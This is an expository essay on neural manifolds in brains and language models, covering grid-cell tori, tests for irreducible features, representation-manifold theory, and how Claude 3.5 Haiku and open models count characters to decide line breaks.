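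The analysis had not used the animal's heading up to that step, but position on the curve closely matched the measured head angle once the starting point and direction of travel were aligned. Equal lengths of curve corresponded to equal turns of the head. In one mouse, position on the ring accounted for about 94% of the covariation between cells, leaving little for a second variable to explain. The ring was essentially the same in REM sleep, when the animal's surroundings could not have supplied the angle. In non-REM sleep, the activity formed a cone instead, with the population's overall firing rate as a second coordinate.

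Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex provide a two-dimensional example. Each cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a hexagonal lattice. Grid cells that work together form a group called a module. Because the firing pattern repeats in two directions, theory predicts that a module's joint activity lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. When the animal travels far enough in either direction, the activity returns to where it started.

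Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 7,671 units in three rats and identified six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells. For one module, they reduced the activity of 149 cells to six dimensions and then to three for plotting, and the plot looked like a doughnut. Such a plot cannot establish that the activity forms a torus, so they analysed the six-dimensional data with a close relative of persistent homology. A torus should show four long-lived features: one connected piece, two circular holes and an enclosed cavity. All six modules had them, and each feature lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

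The rats also ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, which distorted the lattices of individual cells. The torus persisted, and the vast majority of cells still fired at one spot on it. Between the two environments, a cell's spot moved by about 32 degrees on average, compared with 136 degrees for shuffled cells. In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted the cells' firing better than the rat's position in the open arena did. The torus also persisted in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. One location on the torus therefore describes most of these cells in both environments, whereas a description based on the places where they fire would have to be redone for every new environment.

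Later work supports the finding but complicates its explanation. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports the torus in head-fixed mice running on a wheel, so the two dimensions did not come from two-dimensional movement. di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, found that neural oscillations play a key part in making the torus appear. Because we can't tell from a shape in the data what produces it, *The geometry of cognition* (2026) distinguishes manifolds, which are shapes, from attractors, which are candidate mechanisms for holding activity on a shape. The head-direction researchers had some evidence for a mechanism, because activity that strayed from the ring tended to return to it.

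Tuning curves are compatible with this view. Responses in the visual cortex to the orientation of a stimulus also form a ring, and *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* points out that the cells' tuning curves jointly determine its shape. But to plot a tuning curve, an experimenter must already know which quantity to put on the horizontal axis. The head-direction researchers recovered both the ring and the tuning curves from the activity alone, which required methods that allow for curvature. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, show that two families of code often seen in the brain trace shapes so far from flat that the usual analyses, which look for lines and planes, would miss them completely.

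### When a feature cannot be split

A researcher can plot any two numbers in a plane, so a two-dimensional picture does not prove that a network has a two-dimensional feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, offer a criterion. They treat a feature as a function $\mathbf{f}$ that assigns a list of numbers to each input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation $R$ and shift $\mathbf{c}$ divide it into two parts,

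$$R\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{c} = \begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{a}\\ \mathbf{b}\end{pmatrix},$$

that are either statistically independent or never active together. Their example of independent parts is the latitude and longitude of a place. For parts that never occur together they suggest the breed of a dog, with one direction per breed. In both cases a list of the parts loses nothing. A feature that no rotation and shift can divide in either way is irreducible, and Engels and colleagues regard only these as true multi-dimensional features.

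Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so there is a graded test for each. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all possible divisions:

$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min\, I(\mathbf{a};\mathbf{b})$$

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one part reveals about the other, so independent parts give zero. The mixture index is

$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},\,c}\; P\!\left(|\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E\big[(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c)^2\big]}\right).$$

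This amounts to laying a thin, straight band across the cloud of points where it contains the most points, and recording the share inside. If one part is often exactly zero while the other is active, a band along the line where that part is zero contains a large share of the points.

Three simple shapes show why both tests are necessary. The first is a circle with its points spread evenly around it. The second is a square, filled by two independent numbers that are each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The third is a cross, formed by two numbers with the same range that are each active half the time and never both at once. The indices below are for $\epsilon = 0.1$, the value that Engels and colleagues used.

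| Shape | Separability index | Mixture index | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | unlimited | 0.22 | irreducible |
| Two unrelated numbers | 0 bits | 0.11 | splits into independent parts |
| Two numbers never active together | 1 bit | 0.52 | splits into exclusive parts |

On the circle, the horizontal coordinate fixes the vertical one except for its sign, and this holds however the axes are turned. Without noise, the two coordinates therefore share unlimited information, although a real estimate will be finite. They are also uncorrelated, so a researcher who checked only for correlation would wrongly call them separate. In the mixture test, the best band lies just inside the rim and catches 79 of the 360 degrees. The square passes that test more easily than the circle does, and only the separability test shows that its coordinates are independent. The cross's coordinates share one bit,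 because knowing that one is active reveals that the other is not, and the mixture test is needed to show that the cross is a mixture.

Engels and colleagues applied the tests to groups of similar autoencoder atoms in GPT-2, an early language model. The group for days of the week, which looks like a ring when plotted, scored 0.95 bits and 0.475. Those figures are closer to the cross than to an ideal circle, unsurprisingly for seven noisy clumps of points, so the scores alone are not enough to establish a ring. They are more useful for ranking groups, and those for days, months and years, which the researchers had already picked out by eye, ranked among the most irreducible.

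### Linear but not one-dimensional

Engels and colleagues later used a footnote to clear up some confusion over the word "linear" in that paper's title. They divide the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that every feature lies along a single line and that a model's state is a sparse sum of features, and they dispute only the first. A ring of weekdays is linear in the sense that it lies in a flat, low-dimensional part of activation space and adds to whatever else the model represents.

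Chris Olah's note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which distinguished single directions from mathematical linearity, also explains what linearity implies for a curve. If a feature's intensity scales its vector, every point on the curve lies on a ray from the origin, and moving along the ray changes only how strongly the feature is present. If a model placed years on a straight line through the origin, with 1950 twice as far out as 1925, a half-strength 1950 would be identical to a full-strength 1925. To avoid this, the model has to give different years different directions, so that the angle represents the year and the length represents its strength. A ring of weekdays whose strength varies then becomes a cone, which is how Engels and colleagues describe the shapes they found.

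This account also explains why evidence for single directions is compatible with curves. Someone who trains a probe for Tuesday, or adds a Tuesday vector to a model's activations, is working with one ray, which has a fixed meaning and behaves just like a one-dimensional feature. Olah describes a linear multi-dimensional feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of them privileged.

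Someone who prefers to list separate features could accept that description and list a sample of the rays. What lies between those rays helps determine whether the surface is more than a convenient description. Olah suggests that if a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, it is more natural to describe the days of the week as one continuous feature than as seven features that occur in similar contexts.

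### Distance along a curve

If a curve is the unit of interpretation, its lengths and bends should mean something. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) give conditions under which they do. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the days of the year with the number of days from one to another. The first of their two assumptions is that a continuous, one-to-one map $\phi$ takes each value $z$ to a vector of length 1. The vectors then form a shape with the same topology as the values, so a yearly cycle gives a loop and a century gives a curve with two ends.

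The second assumption concerns cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which researchers commonly use to compare representations. For values that are close together, it depends only on their distance $d$:

$$\cos\angle\big(\phi(z),\phi(z')\big) = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big), \qquad g'(0)<0$$

The function $g$ can otherwise be almost anything smooth. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For a very small $d$ this comes to about $-2g'(0)\,d^2$, so a small step in the value always produces a proportional step in activation space. Adding up the small steps along any path gives their theorem,

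$$\text{length on the manifold} = \sqrt{-2g'(0)} \times \text{length in the feature}.$$

The proportionality holds only for distance measured along the curve, not for straight-line distance. On a circle of radius 1, opposite points are 2 apart in a straight line but about 3.14 apart along the curve. Cosine similarity can therefore be a poor guide to how far apart two distant dates are, even when the similarities between nearby dates determine the whole geometry.

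Modell and colleagues tested this by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route through the links. For dates, taken from an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors, route length correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates around the yearly cycle. Colours fitted a wheel of hues less well. In GPT-2, the years 1900 to 1999 fell in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were too far apart. When they instead measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year OpenAI released GPT-2, the correlation with route length rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

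The result for years is weaker evidence than the one for dates. Any smooth curve that doesn't cross itself matches a straight scale perfectly if the researcher can stretch the scale to fit, so the test is most informative when the scale is fixed in advance. Modell and colleagues adopted the logarithm after the plain scale had failed, though it is a plausible choice, since a model trained on recent text might well separate recent years more finely. For the dates and colours, they also had to discard all but the first few principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most, and they doubt that the discarded components were just noise.

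### Adding manifolds together

A model represents many things at once, so an account based on curves has to explain how they combine. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write the activation vector as an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i\in S} \mathbf{f}_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Here $S$ is the small set of manifolds in use for the current input, $m_i$ is a position on manifold $\mathcal{M}_i$, and the function $\mathbf{f}_i$ maps that position to a vector in activation space. For a token in a sentence about a cold Tuesday in March, $S$ might include a ring of weekdays, a ring of months and a curve of temperatures.

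The linear representation hypothesis is a special case. If each manifold is a ray, a position on it is a single number $a_i \geq 0$, and the function simply multiplies a fixed direction by that number, so that $\mathbf{f}_i(a_i) = a_i\mathbf{d}_i$. The equation becomes

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i\in S} a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

which is the familiar sparse sum of directions. For a ring of radius $r$, by contrast, the function is $\mathbf{f}_i(\theta) = r\cos\theta\,\mathbf{u} + r\sin\theta\,\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. A list of $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ as two separate directions would leave out that the squares of their strengths always add up to $r^2$.

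The view based on curves assumes more than the view based on one-dimensional features, so it could be false where the looser view is true. Engels and colleagues say of their own version that a sum of multi-dimensional features is also a sum of one-dimensional ones, with added conditions on which of them belong together. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that real networks satisfy their equation. They use it as a precise case to reason about, and they call the word "manifold" partly convention and "partly hope".

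### The programme and its main difficulty

In May 2026 Goodfire, which published Cammarata's defence of neurons that autumn, argued in *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) for making curves and surfaces central to interpretability. The series has four posts, which cover the general case, steering, arithmetic in a language model and sparse autoencoders. In the first, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues compare geometric structures to the data structures of an ordinary program. They argue that nobody can fully explain what a network computes without knowing the shapes it computes with, just as someone who didn't know what bits are could learn a little about how a laptop sorts a list but could not fully explain it. They hope that understanding both the shapes and the computation will let developers predict when models fail, then debug and audit them.

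Their first demonstration uses a small network that predicts the next image of a car in a valley. The network's vectors for different car positions lie along a curve. When the researchers moved the activity along this curve, the predicted car moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the images became garbled or the car jumped elsewhere. This is good evidence that the curve matters to the network's output, but the researchers had built a world with few variables and knew what to look for.

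To explain part of a language model with a curve, researchers have to say which quantity varies along it and on what scale. They usually don't know, and this is the most serious objection to the programme. Modell and colleagues admit that their method needs a reasonable initial guess, that such a guess may be hard to make for something like emotions, and that doing this by hand will not scale. Much of the evidence that curves are common also depends on researchers choosing the quantity first. Bhalla and colleagues found curves for ages, temperatures, colours and days by writing sentences that varied each one. This shows that curves are common among the quantities researchers think of, but not how much of a model they account for. Engels's team searched without choosing a quantity first, but found most of the groups of atoms it plotted unremarkable. Of about 2,000 groups from the larger model,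 Mistral 7B, only the days and the months were clearly interesting. However, the team's plots were flat projections, which could have hidden more complicated shapes.

The head-direction ring shows that researchers can sometimes find a curve before they know what quantity it represents. But the thalamic cells encoded almost nothing except heading, so their raw activity already formed a ring. In a language model, however, the activity is a sum of contributions from many manifolds, and researchers have to separate one from the rest before they can see its shape. Engels and colleagues did this with the atoms of a sparse autoencoder, so their search for surfaces started from a list of directions.

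Goodfire's automated search of a language model found at least one surface that nobody had specified in advance. The words on it are arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". Twenty-three autoencoder atoms reconstruct the surface. Their automatic labels include words beginning with "Hor", geometry problems about triangles, and party names in legal opinions, but none is about rhyme. A person still had to look at the words on the surface and recognise what they had in common.

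## The case that features and curves describe the same thing: character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Goodfire's researchers could describe the rhyme surface either as a shape or as a list of atoms. On a third view of continuous quantities, a list of features and a curve can describe the same object, and researchers need the features to find it and the curve to understand it. The most detailed argument for this view comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025), which explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, determines when to end a line of text.

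### The line-breaking task

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To predict the next token in such a document, a model must determine whether the next word will fit on the current line. Its input is only a sequence of tokens, with no indication of how many characters each one contains or how wide the lines are. It therefore has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and compare the result with the length of the word it would write next.

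The study's main example is a passage with lines of up to 50 characters. The current line has reached 42 characters and ends in the word "called". The next word should be "aluminum", which takes up ten characters, counting the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight remain, so the line must break before the word. Haiku assigns a probability of 0.79 to a newline, the token that ends a line.

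Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a varied collection of prose and rewrapped it at 28 line widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

### Ten features and one curve

The researchers first studied Haiku with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several layers at once, in this case with 10 million atoms. On the word "called", one atom seemed to respond to lines of 35 to 55 characters and another to lines of 45 to 65. To find more like them, the researchers averaged every atom's activation at each character count (the number of characters since the last newline). Ten atoms had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count.

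The ten tuning curves overlap, so two features are active at most counts, and the curves widen as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells on a track and note that the brain's responses to number widen in the same way.

The researchers then averaged the layer 2 residual stream over all tokens with the same count, which gave one point in activation space for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components account for 95% of the variance among these points. The points form a twisting curve in those six dimensions, and it looks like a helix in the first three. The twisting lets many counts fit in a few dimensions and remain distinguishable. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the averages followed nearly the same curve, with slight kinks at the features' directions.

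A cruder test would have missed the curve. A linear probe, which predicts the count from a single direction, reaches an $R^2$ of 0.985 after layer 1, so it accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the count. It would be natural to conclude that Haiku keeps the count on a straight line, but a half-circle would do just as well. Suppose the counts sit at equal steps along a half-circle, so that each corresponds to an angle $\theta$ between 0 and $\pi$, and give the probe both coordinates, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. The sine is no help because it rises and falls symmetrically. The best linear prediction therefore uses the cosine alone, and it achieves

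$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\theta,\cos\theta)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\cos\theta)} = \frac{(2/\pi)^2}{(\pi^2/12)(1/2)} = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.986.$$

The probe would also distort the spacing between counts. Neighbouring counts are equally far apart all along the half-circle, but the cosine hardly changes near the ends, so neighbours there would have almost identical values along the probe's direction.

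The researchers tested whether Haiku uses this subspace by setting the activity within it to zero at one early layer. This had a large effect on Haiku's loss only where the next token was a newline. Such an experiment can also disrupt other features that the subspace may carry in superposition, but the researchers think this is less likely here because the subspace is active on so many tokens.

They also changed the count directly. In the "aluminum" passage they subtracted the average activation for the true count of 42 and added the average for some other count $c$:

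$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \boldsymbol\mu_{42} + \boldsymbol\mu_{c}$$

They did this in three neighbouring early layers, and gave the word before "called" a count six lower so that the two tokens agreed. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the activation changed whether Haiku broke the line, which is good evidence that Haiku reads the count from this subspace. The result does not favour the curve over the features, because replacing one average with another can be described equally well as turning some features down and others up.

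### How attention heads build the count

Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, do most of the counting. For each token, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 across that token and earlier ones. It transforms their vectors with a fixed matrix, takes their weighted average, and adds the result to the residual stream. In the archival version of the study, Gurnee and colleagues report that attention heads affect the count four times as much as the MLPs do.

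They describe a simple way for one head to count. Suppose the head gives a small weight $\alpha$ to each token since the last newline and the rest of its weight to the newline itself. The newline contributes nothing, and each other token contributes a vector in a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}$, scaled by its length $\ell_t$ in characters. The output is then

$$\sum_t \alpha\,\ell_t\,\mathbf{d} = \alpha\,c\,\mathbf{d},$$

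where $c$ is the character count. The count appears as a distance along a ray. This works until the weight runs out, after $1/\alpha$ tokens.

Haiku's heads are less exact than this, and several of them contribute to the count. One head in layer 0, the model's first layer, attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line. During this stretch it promotes counts of 5 to 20 and suppresses counts of 30 to 80, which is a reasonable guess because three tokens usually come to about 15 characters. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens and no longer reaches the newline. It then defaults to a count of 40, or about eight tokens of five characters each, and adjusts that estimate down if the tokens it attends to are short or up if they are long.

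Other heads make the switch at different distances from the newline. Each layer-0 head's output lies close to a ray, but the sum of these outputs traces a curve. As the line grows, the sum moves mainly in the direction of whichever head's output is changing, and it turns when another head's output starts to change. The layer-1 heads use the token lengths again, along with the rough count from layer 0, to produce a sharper estimate. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads across the two layers raise this to 0.97.

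The result is still approximate. A classifier trained to pick the exact count from 150 possibilities was typically off by five characters. An error of that size can determine whether a word fits, though it is consistent with the features' broad tuning curves.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku represents the line width at the newline tokens. Each newline activates features for the length of the line it ends, and these features tile the range of widths much as the ten features tile the character count. Some later attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the character count with the line width.

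A head decides how much one token should attend to an earlier one by multiplying each token's vector by a learned matrix and taking the dot product of the results. A simplified version with two circles shows how this can measure a difference. Put the count $i$ at angle $\omega i$ on one circle and the width $k$ at angle $\omega k$ on another. The head's matrices can bring both circles into the same plane and turn the count's circle by a further angle $\omega\varepsilon$. The dot product is then

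$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega(i+\varepsilon)\\ \sin\omega(i+\varepsilon)\end{pmatrix}\cdot\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega k\\ \sin\omega k\end{pmatrix} = \cos\omega(k-i-\varepsilon).$$

The dot product is largest when $k-i=\varepsilon$, so the head attends most strongly to the newline when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. This would not work if the count and the width were each represented along a straight line, because the dot product would then multiply the count by the width. A line with 42 characters out of 50 would get the same score as one with 30 out of 70, since both products are 2,100, although 8 characters remain in the first and 40 in the second.

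Haiku's matrices transform its more complicated curves in a very similar way. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the residual stream, the direction for each character count is most similar to the direction for the equal line width, but the cosine similarity between them reaches only about 0.25. After multiplication by a boundary head's matrices, it reaches nearly 1, and each count now matches a slightly greater width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

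A single matrix can slide a curve along itself if the curve is made of Fourier modes, because each mode is a circle that the matrix can turn by its own angle. Most twisting curves can't be slid this way. Haiku's curve is fairly close to the Fourier form. Fourier modes explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible.

Haiku combines about three boundary heads with different offsets to measure the space left, because one head is not enough. The first head examined gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, much as a single unit in the four-unit example could not distinguish 30 degrees from 150. One head's output varies most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, another's from 10 to 20, and another's from 5 to 15. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but their sum traces a curve in two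 dimensions that spaces the values evenly. Removing these two dimensions from the activations again had a large effect only on newline predictions.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

Near the end of the model, Haiku represents two numbers that it has to compare, the characters remaining and the length of the next token. The researchers averaged the activations for each value of each number, from 1 to 15, and found that the two sets of averages curve only moderately and lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

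This arrangement makes the comparison easy. If we ignore the curvature and write the state as $\mathbf{x} = i\,\mathbf{u} + j\,\mathbf{v}$, where $i$ characters remain, the next token has $j$, and $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, then

$$(\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{u})\cdot\mathbf{x} = j - i.$$

The line should break when this is positive, so a single direction and a threshold are enough to make the decision, even though the two quantities began on strongly curved manifolds. On real text, a boundary the researchers derived from the averages had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen place where the line breaks scores higher than one where it doesn't 91% of the time. Some of the error comes from Haiku's imperfect predictions of the next token.

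The account of this last step is less complete than the rest. Haiku does not simply move the probability of every word that is too long to the newline. The researchers did not work out how it handles words of several tokens, or how it combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the width. For the choice of "aluminum" as the next word, they had only features and no curve.

### An error that the mechanism predicts

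The account of the attention heads also led the researchers to a way of making Haiku miscount. On a wider range of text, they noticed that heads which normally attend from one newline to the previous one sometimes attend to the characters "@@" instead. In files that record changes to code, "@@" marks a place where it could make sense to restart the count. The researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" passage, where it has no such meaning, without changing the length of the line. The heads still attended to it, and Haiku no longer predicted the newline properly.

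They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most lowered the newline's probability moderately and left it as the top prediction. A few had a much larger effect, and most of these also looked like pieces of code or separators. Pairs that drew more of the counting heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

Someone who knew only that Haiku breaks lines well probably wouldn't guess that "@@" in particular would confuse it, so the result supports the account of how the heads count. It provides less evidence about how best to describe the count, because the researchers found the weakness by studying where the heads attend, and an interpreter who thought only in terms of separate features could have found it too.

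### The features came first

Gurnee and colleagues argue that their two descriptions are "dual". In the feature description, Haiku's estimate of the count is the activations of the ten features, and a boundary head's action is a table of weights between count features and width features. In the curve description, the estimate is a position on the curve, and the head turns one curve to line up with another. The researchers expect other geometric structures in models to usually have both kinds of description.

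The order of discovery is an important part of the researchers' case. They first tried probes and swapping activations between prompts, but made little progress. They did not know to look separately for the line width and the character count, did not expect the width to appear only on newline tokens, and began with one-dimensional regression probes. They made their breakthrough with an attribution graph, a map of which features drive others on a single prompt. The graph showed one feature for previous lines of 40 to 60 characters and another for a current count of 35 to 50. Several counting features were often active together at different strengths, which made the researchers suspect a curve.

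The features were less helpful on their own. The researchers saw dozens related to newlines but could not tell them apart by reading the texts that activated them. The differences became clear only when they plotted each feature's activity against the character count on text they had wrapped themselves, and to do that they had to have already guessed the variable.

The features and their connections may describe the computation correctly, but they break it into so many pieces that the description is needlessly complicated. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". Describing the computation with the curve is simpler, but finding the curve takes the same guesswork and manual effort that Modell and colleagues described. Gurnee and colleagues therefore call their study an existence proof and ask for methods that would find such structures automatically.

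Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* starts from the geometry and reaches a similar position. It accepts that sparse autoencoders are still useful for decomposing activations.

### Can a much longer description be equivalent?

For a single token, the feature description is not much longer than the curve description, since two or three features are active and the curve needs one number. Specifying the whole curve as 150 points in six dimensions takes 900 numbers. The ten features' directions take only 60 numbers in the same space, plus a tuning curve for each feature, so the features are, if anything, a good compression of the curve.

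The extra complexity of the feature description comes from the interactions between features. If ten features cover the character count and another ten cover the line width, a boundary head has 100 weights between them, and three heads have 300. The geometric description gives each head one offset. Those offsets are implicit in the weights, because the large weights in each head's table lie along a diagonal, but a person reading one weight at a time could easily miss this. The geometric description also led to a correct prediction. After finding one boundary head, the researchers reasoned that there had to be others, because its nearly one-dimensional output could not produce a curve by itself.

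As in the four-unit example, the list of features also allows states that the curve does not, such as a token on which the features for 10 and 120 characters are both strongly active. Recording which features are active together amounts to adding the curve, so the two descriptions are equivalent only if the list includes how the features vary together.

The curve also leaves out information, because each of its 150 points is an average over every token with that count, regardless of what else affects the activations. Gurnee and colleagues found three features that all respond at about 20 to 45 characters. One is active for lines of any width, another responds more strongly to wide lines, and the third responds more strongly to lines that are about to end. The curve does not distinguish these cases. A surface with coordinates for count and width might, but the features showed the difference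 without anyone having to choose those variables in advance.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) address the question mathematically in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They distinguish a dictionary's size, the number of atoms it contains, from its description length, the largest number of atoms that any input needs. They assume that a model's activations are exact sparse sums of atoms with a description length of $K$, that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs at sufficiently varied strengths, and that the atoms are distinct enough for their strengths to be recoverable. Under these conditions, they prove that no other such dictionary can describe the activations exactly with a shorter description length, and that any smaller dictionary needs at least twice the length.

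Peng and colleagues' theorem does not apply to the counting features, because it requires every combination of atoms to occur, and features for distant counts never occur together. If it did apply, it would give a strong reason to treat the features as the model's real parts and the curve as a summary. Without that condition, the choice of atoms can become arbitrary, as it does for a circle. Directions at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees can describe any point on the circle as a sum of at most two neighbours, but directions at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees work equally well, with the same dictionary size and description length. The choice was less arbitrary in Haiku than in the circle, since dictionaries of different sizes had similar tuning curves, but the theorem does not explain this similarity.

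### Counting in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so other researchers could not repeat the experiments on it. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same representation in open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. For each model, they measured how often it predicted the newline correctly and how well a linear probe could read the count from its best layer.

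| Model | Correct newlines | Best probe $R^2$ | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (range for Gemma 3 models) | 0.491 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (range for GPT-2 models) | 0.363 | 6 |

Model size does not explain these differences. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7% of newlines, far fewer than Pythia-410m, a smaller model, and Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matters more. A model may also break lines poorly even if a probe can read its character count. The two Pythia models have almost the same probe score, but the larger one predicts newlines much more often. The smaller one may have the count but lack the later steps that use it.

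In most of the models the average activations formed a smooth curve like Haiku's, and three principal components usually accounted for over 93% of the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B the curve made almost exactly one turn over the length of a line. The best layer was never among the first two, whereas Haiku has a good estimate after layer 1.

One weakness of this reproduction is that every line had the same maximum width. Once a model has inferred that width, the characters used and remaining always add up to 150, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Gurnee and colleagues could separate the two because their lines had many widths. The open-model study also did not test for boundary heads, so it supports their account of the representation more than that of the computation.

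The sparse autoencoders available for these models also contained counting features, many with hill-shaped tuning curves. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B peaked near 62 characters and one in Gemma-2-9B near 69. The peaks of the top 20 features in each model covered nearly the whole line. The directions of the selected features also contained most of the curve in Llama and Gemma-2. This is a weaker test than the Haiku study's, which rebuilt the curve from the features' activations, because a large enough set of directions can contain a curve without dividing it up sensibly.

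Sinii and Balagansky compared the automatic labels on these features with the tuning curves and found that many labels were plausible but only partly related to counting. This is a serious problem for the argument that features help researchers find a model's representations. When a counting feature activates on a word at a certain distance from a newline, a reader will naturally look at the word rather than the distance. Someone who searched the labels for "character count" could conclude that the model has no such representation, even though the features exist and their activations encode the count.

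Researchers have since found similar curves in other models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a helix-like curve in Llama-3.1-8B, with two components that rotate as the count grows and a third that rises almost steadily. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 4B the count looks like a compressed line in the early layers and becomes a clear spiral only at layers 18 to 22, but that interventions on the count's subspace have a stronger effect in layers 0 to 5. A researcher who chose the layer with the clearest curve would therefore be studying the count after its main influence on the prediction.

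### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

Line-breaking may be an unusually favourable case, since Gurnee and colleagues chose a task that models perform well and suggest that this is why the mechanism was so clear. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested whether similar patterns appear in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B for other ordered quantities: how deeply a token is nested in brackets, the indentation of a line of code, a table cell's row and column, and a number's size rounded down to a power of ten.

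The results were mixed. For bracket depth and table columns, one principal component explained over 90% of the variance among the averages. Indentation needed two or three components and number size needed four or five, with no clear order along the curve. In the smaller Gemma model, 15 of the top 20 autoencoder features for brackets responded selectively to particular depths. The tuning curves for number size were erratic, although a linear probe could recover some information about number size.

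The bracket result is weaker evidence for a counting curve than it appears. In the smaller Gemma model, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were almost identical, and only depth 0 was clearly different. This is close to a yes-or-no feature for being inside brackets, which a single direction could describe. The probe for depth also scored at least 99% on its training data but only 53 to 57% on new data.

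Bassi and Tomar also searched for attention heads that twist these representations. For indentation, the highest twist score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B and ranged from 0.21 to 0.33 in the Gemma models. But the score measures how much a head changes the distances between the averages. A head that only rotated a curve would leave those distances unchanged and score zero, so neither a low score nor a high one settles whether a model uses the mechanism found in Haiku.

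When Bassi and Tomar replaced the three main directions for a quantity with those from a token with a different value, probes lost much of their accuracy, while replacing random directions usually had almost no effect. As they acknowledge, this shows where the information is, but not that the model's own predictions depend on it. The Haiku study did show this dependence for line-breaking, since changing the count changed where the model ended the line.

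## Why one number takes several dimensions, and what a curved plot does not prove

Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count is a single number, but the average activations for it trace a curve through six dimensions. Storing the count as a distance along one direction has practical disadvantages for a network, and these explain much of the curve's shape. The shape also has less interesting explanations, so a curved plot is weaker evidence than it looks.

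### The cost of a straight line

To tell a count of 41 from a count of 42 despite interference, a network has to keep their vectors at least some distance δ apart. If the vectors lie on a line, 150 counts take up a length of at least 149δ. Gurnee and colleagues point out that either some vectors must be very long, which transformers handle badly, or the counts must be too close together to distinguish. Long vectors would not help much, because transformers usually rescale the residual stream to a standard length before a layer uses it, and only its direction is preserved. A straight line spans at most 180 degrees as seen from the origin, however long it is, and the directions of values far from the origin crowd together near the two ends of that range.

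Bending the line allows shorter vectors with the same spacing. The table gives the length of the longest vector needed to represent 150 counts with neighbouring counts δ apart. The three circles have equal radii, and as the count runs through its range, the point goes round the first circle once, the second twice and the third three times.

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Longest vector |
|---|---|---|
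| Straight line centred on the origin | 1 | 75δ |
| One circle | 2 | 24δ |
| Three circles | 6 | 11δ |
| A separate perpendicular direction for each count | 150 | 0.7δ |

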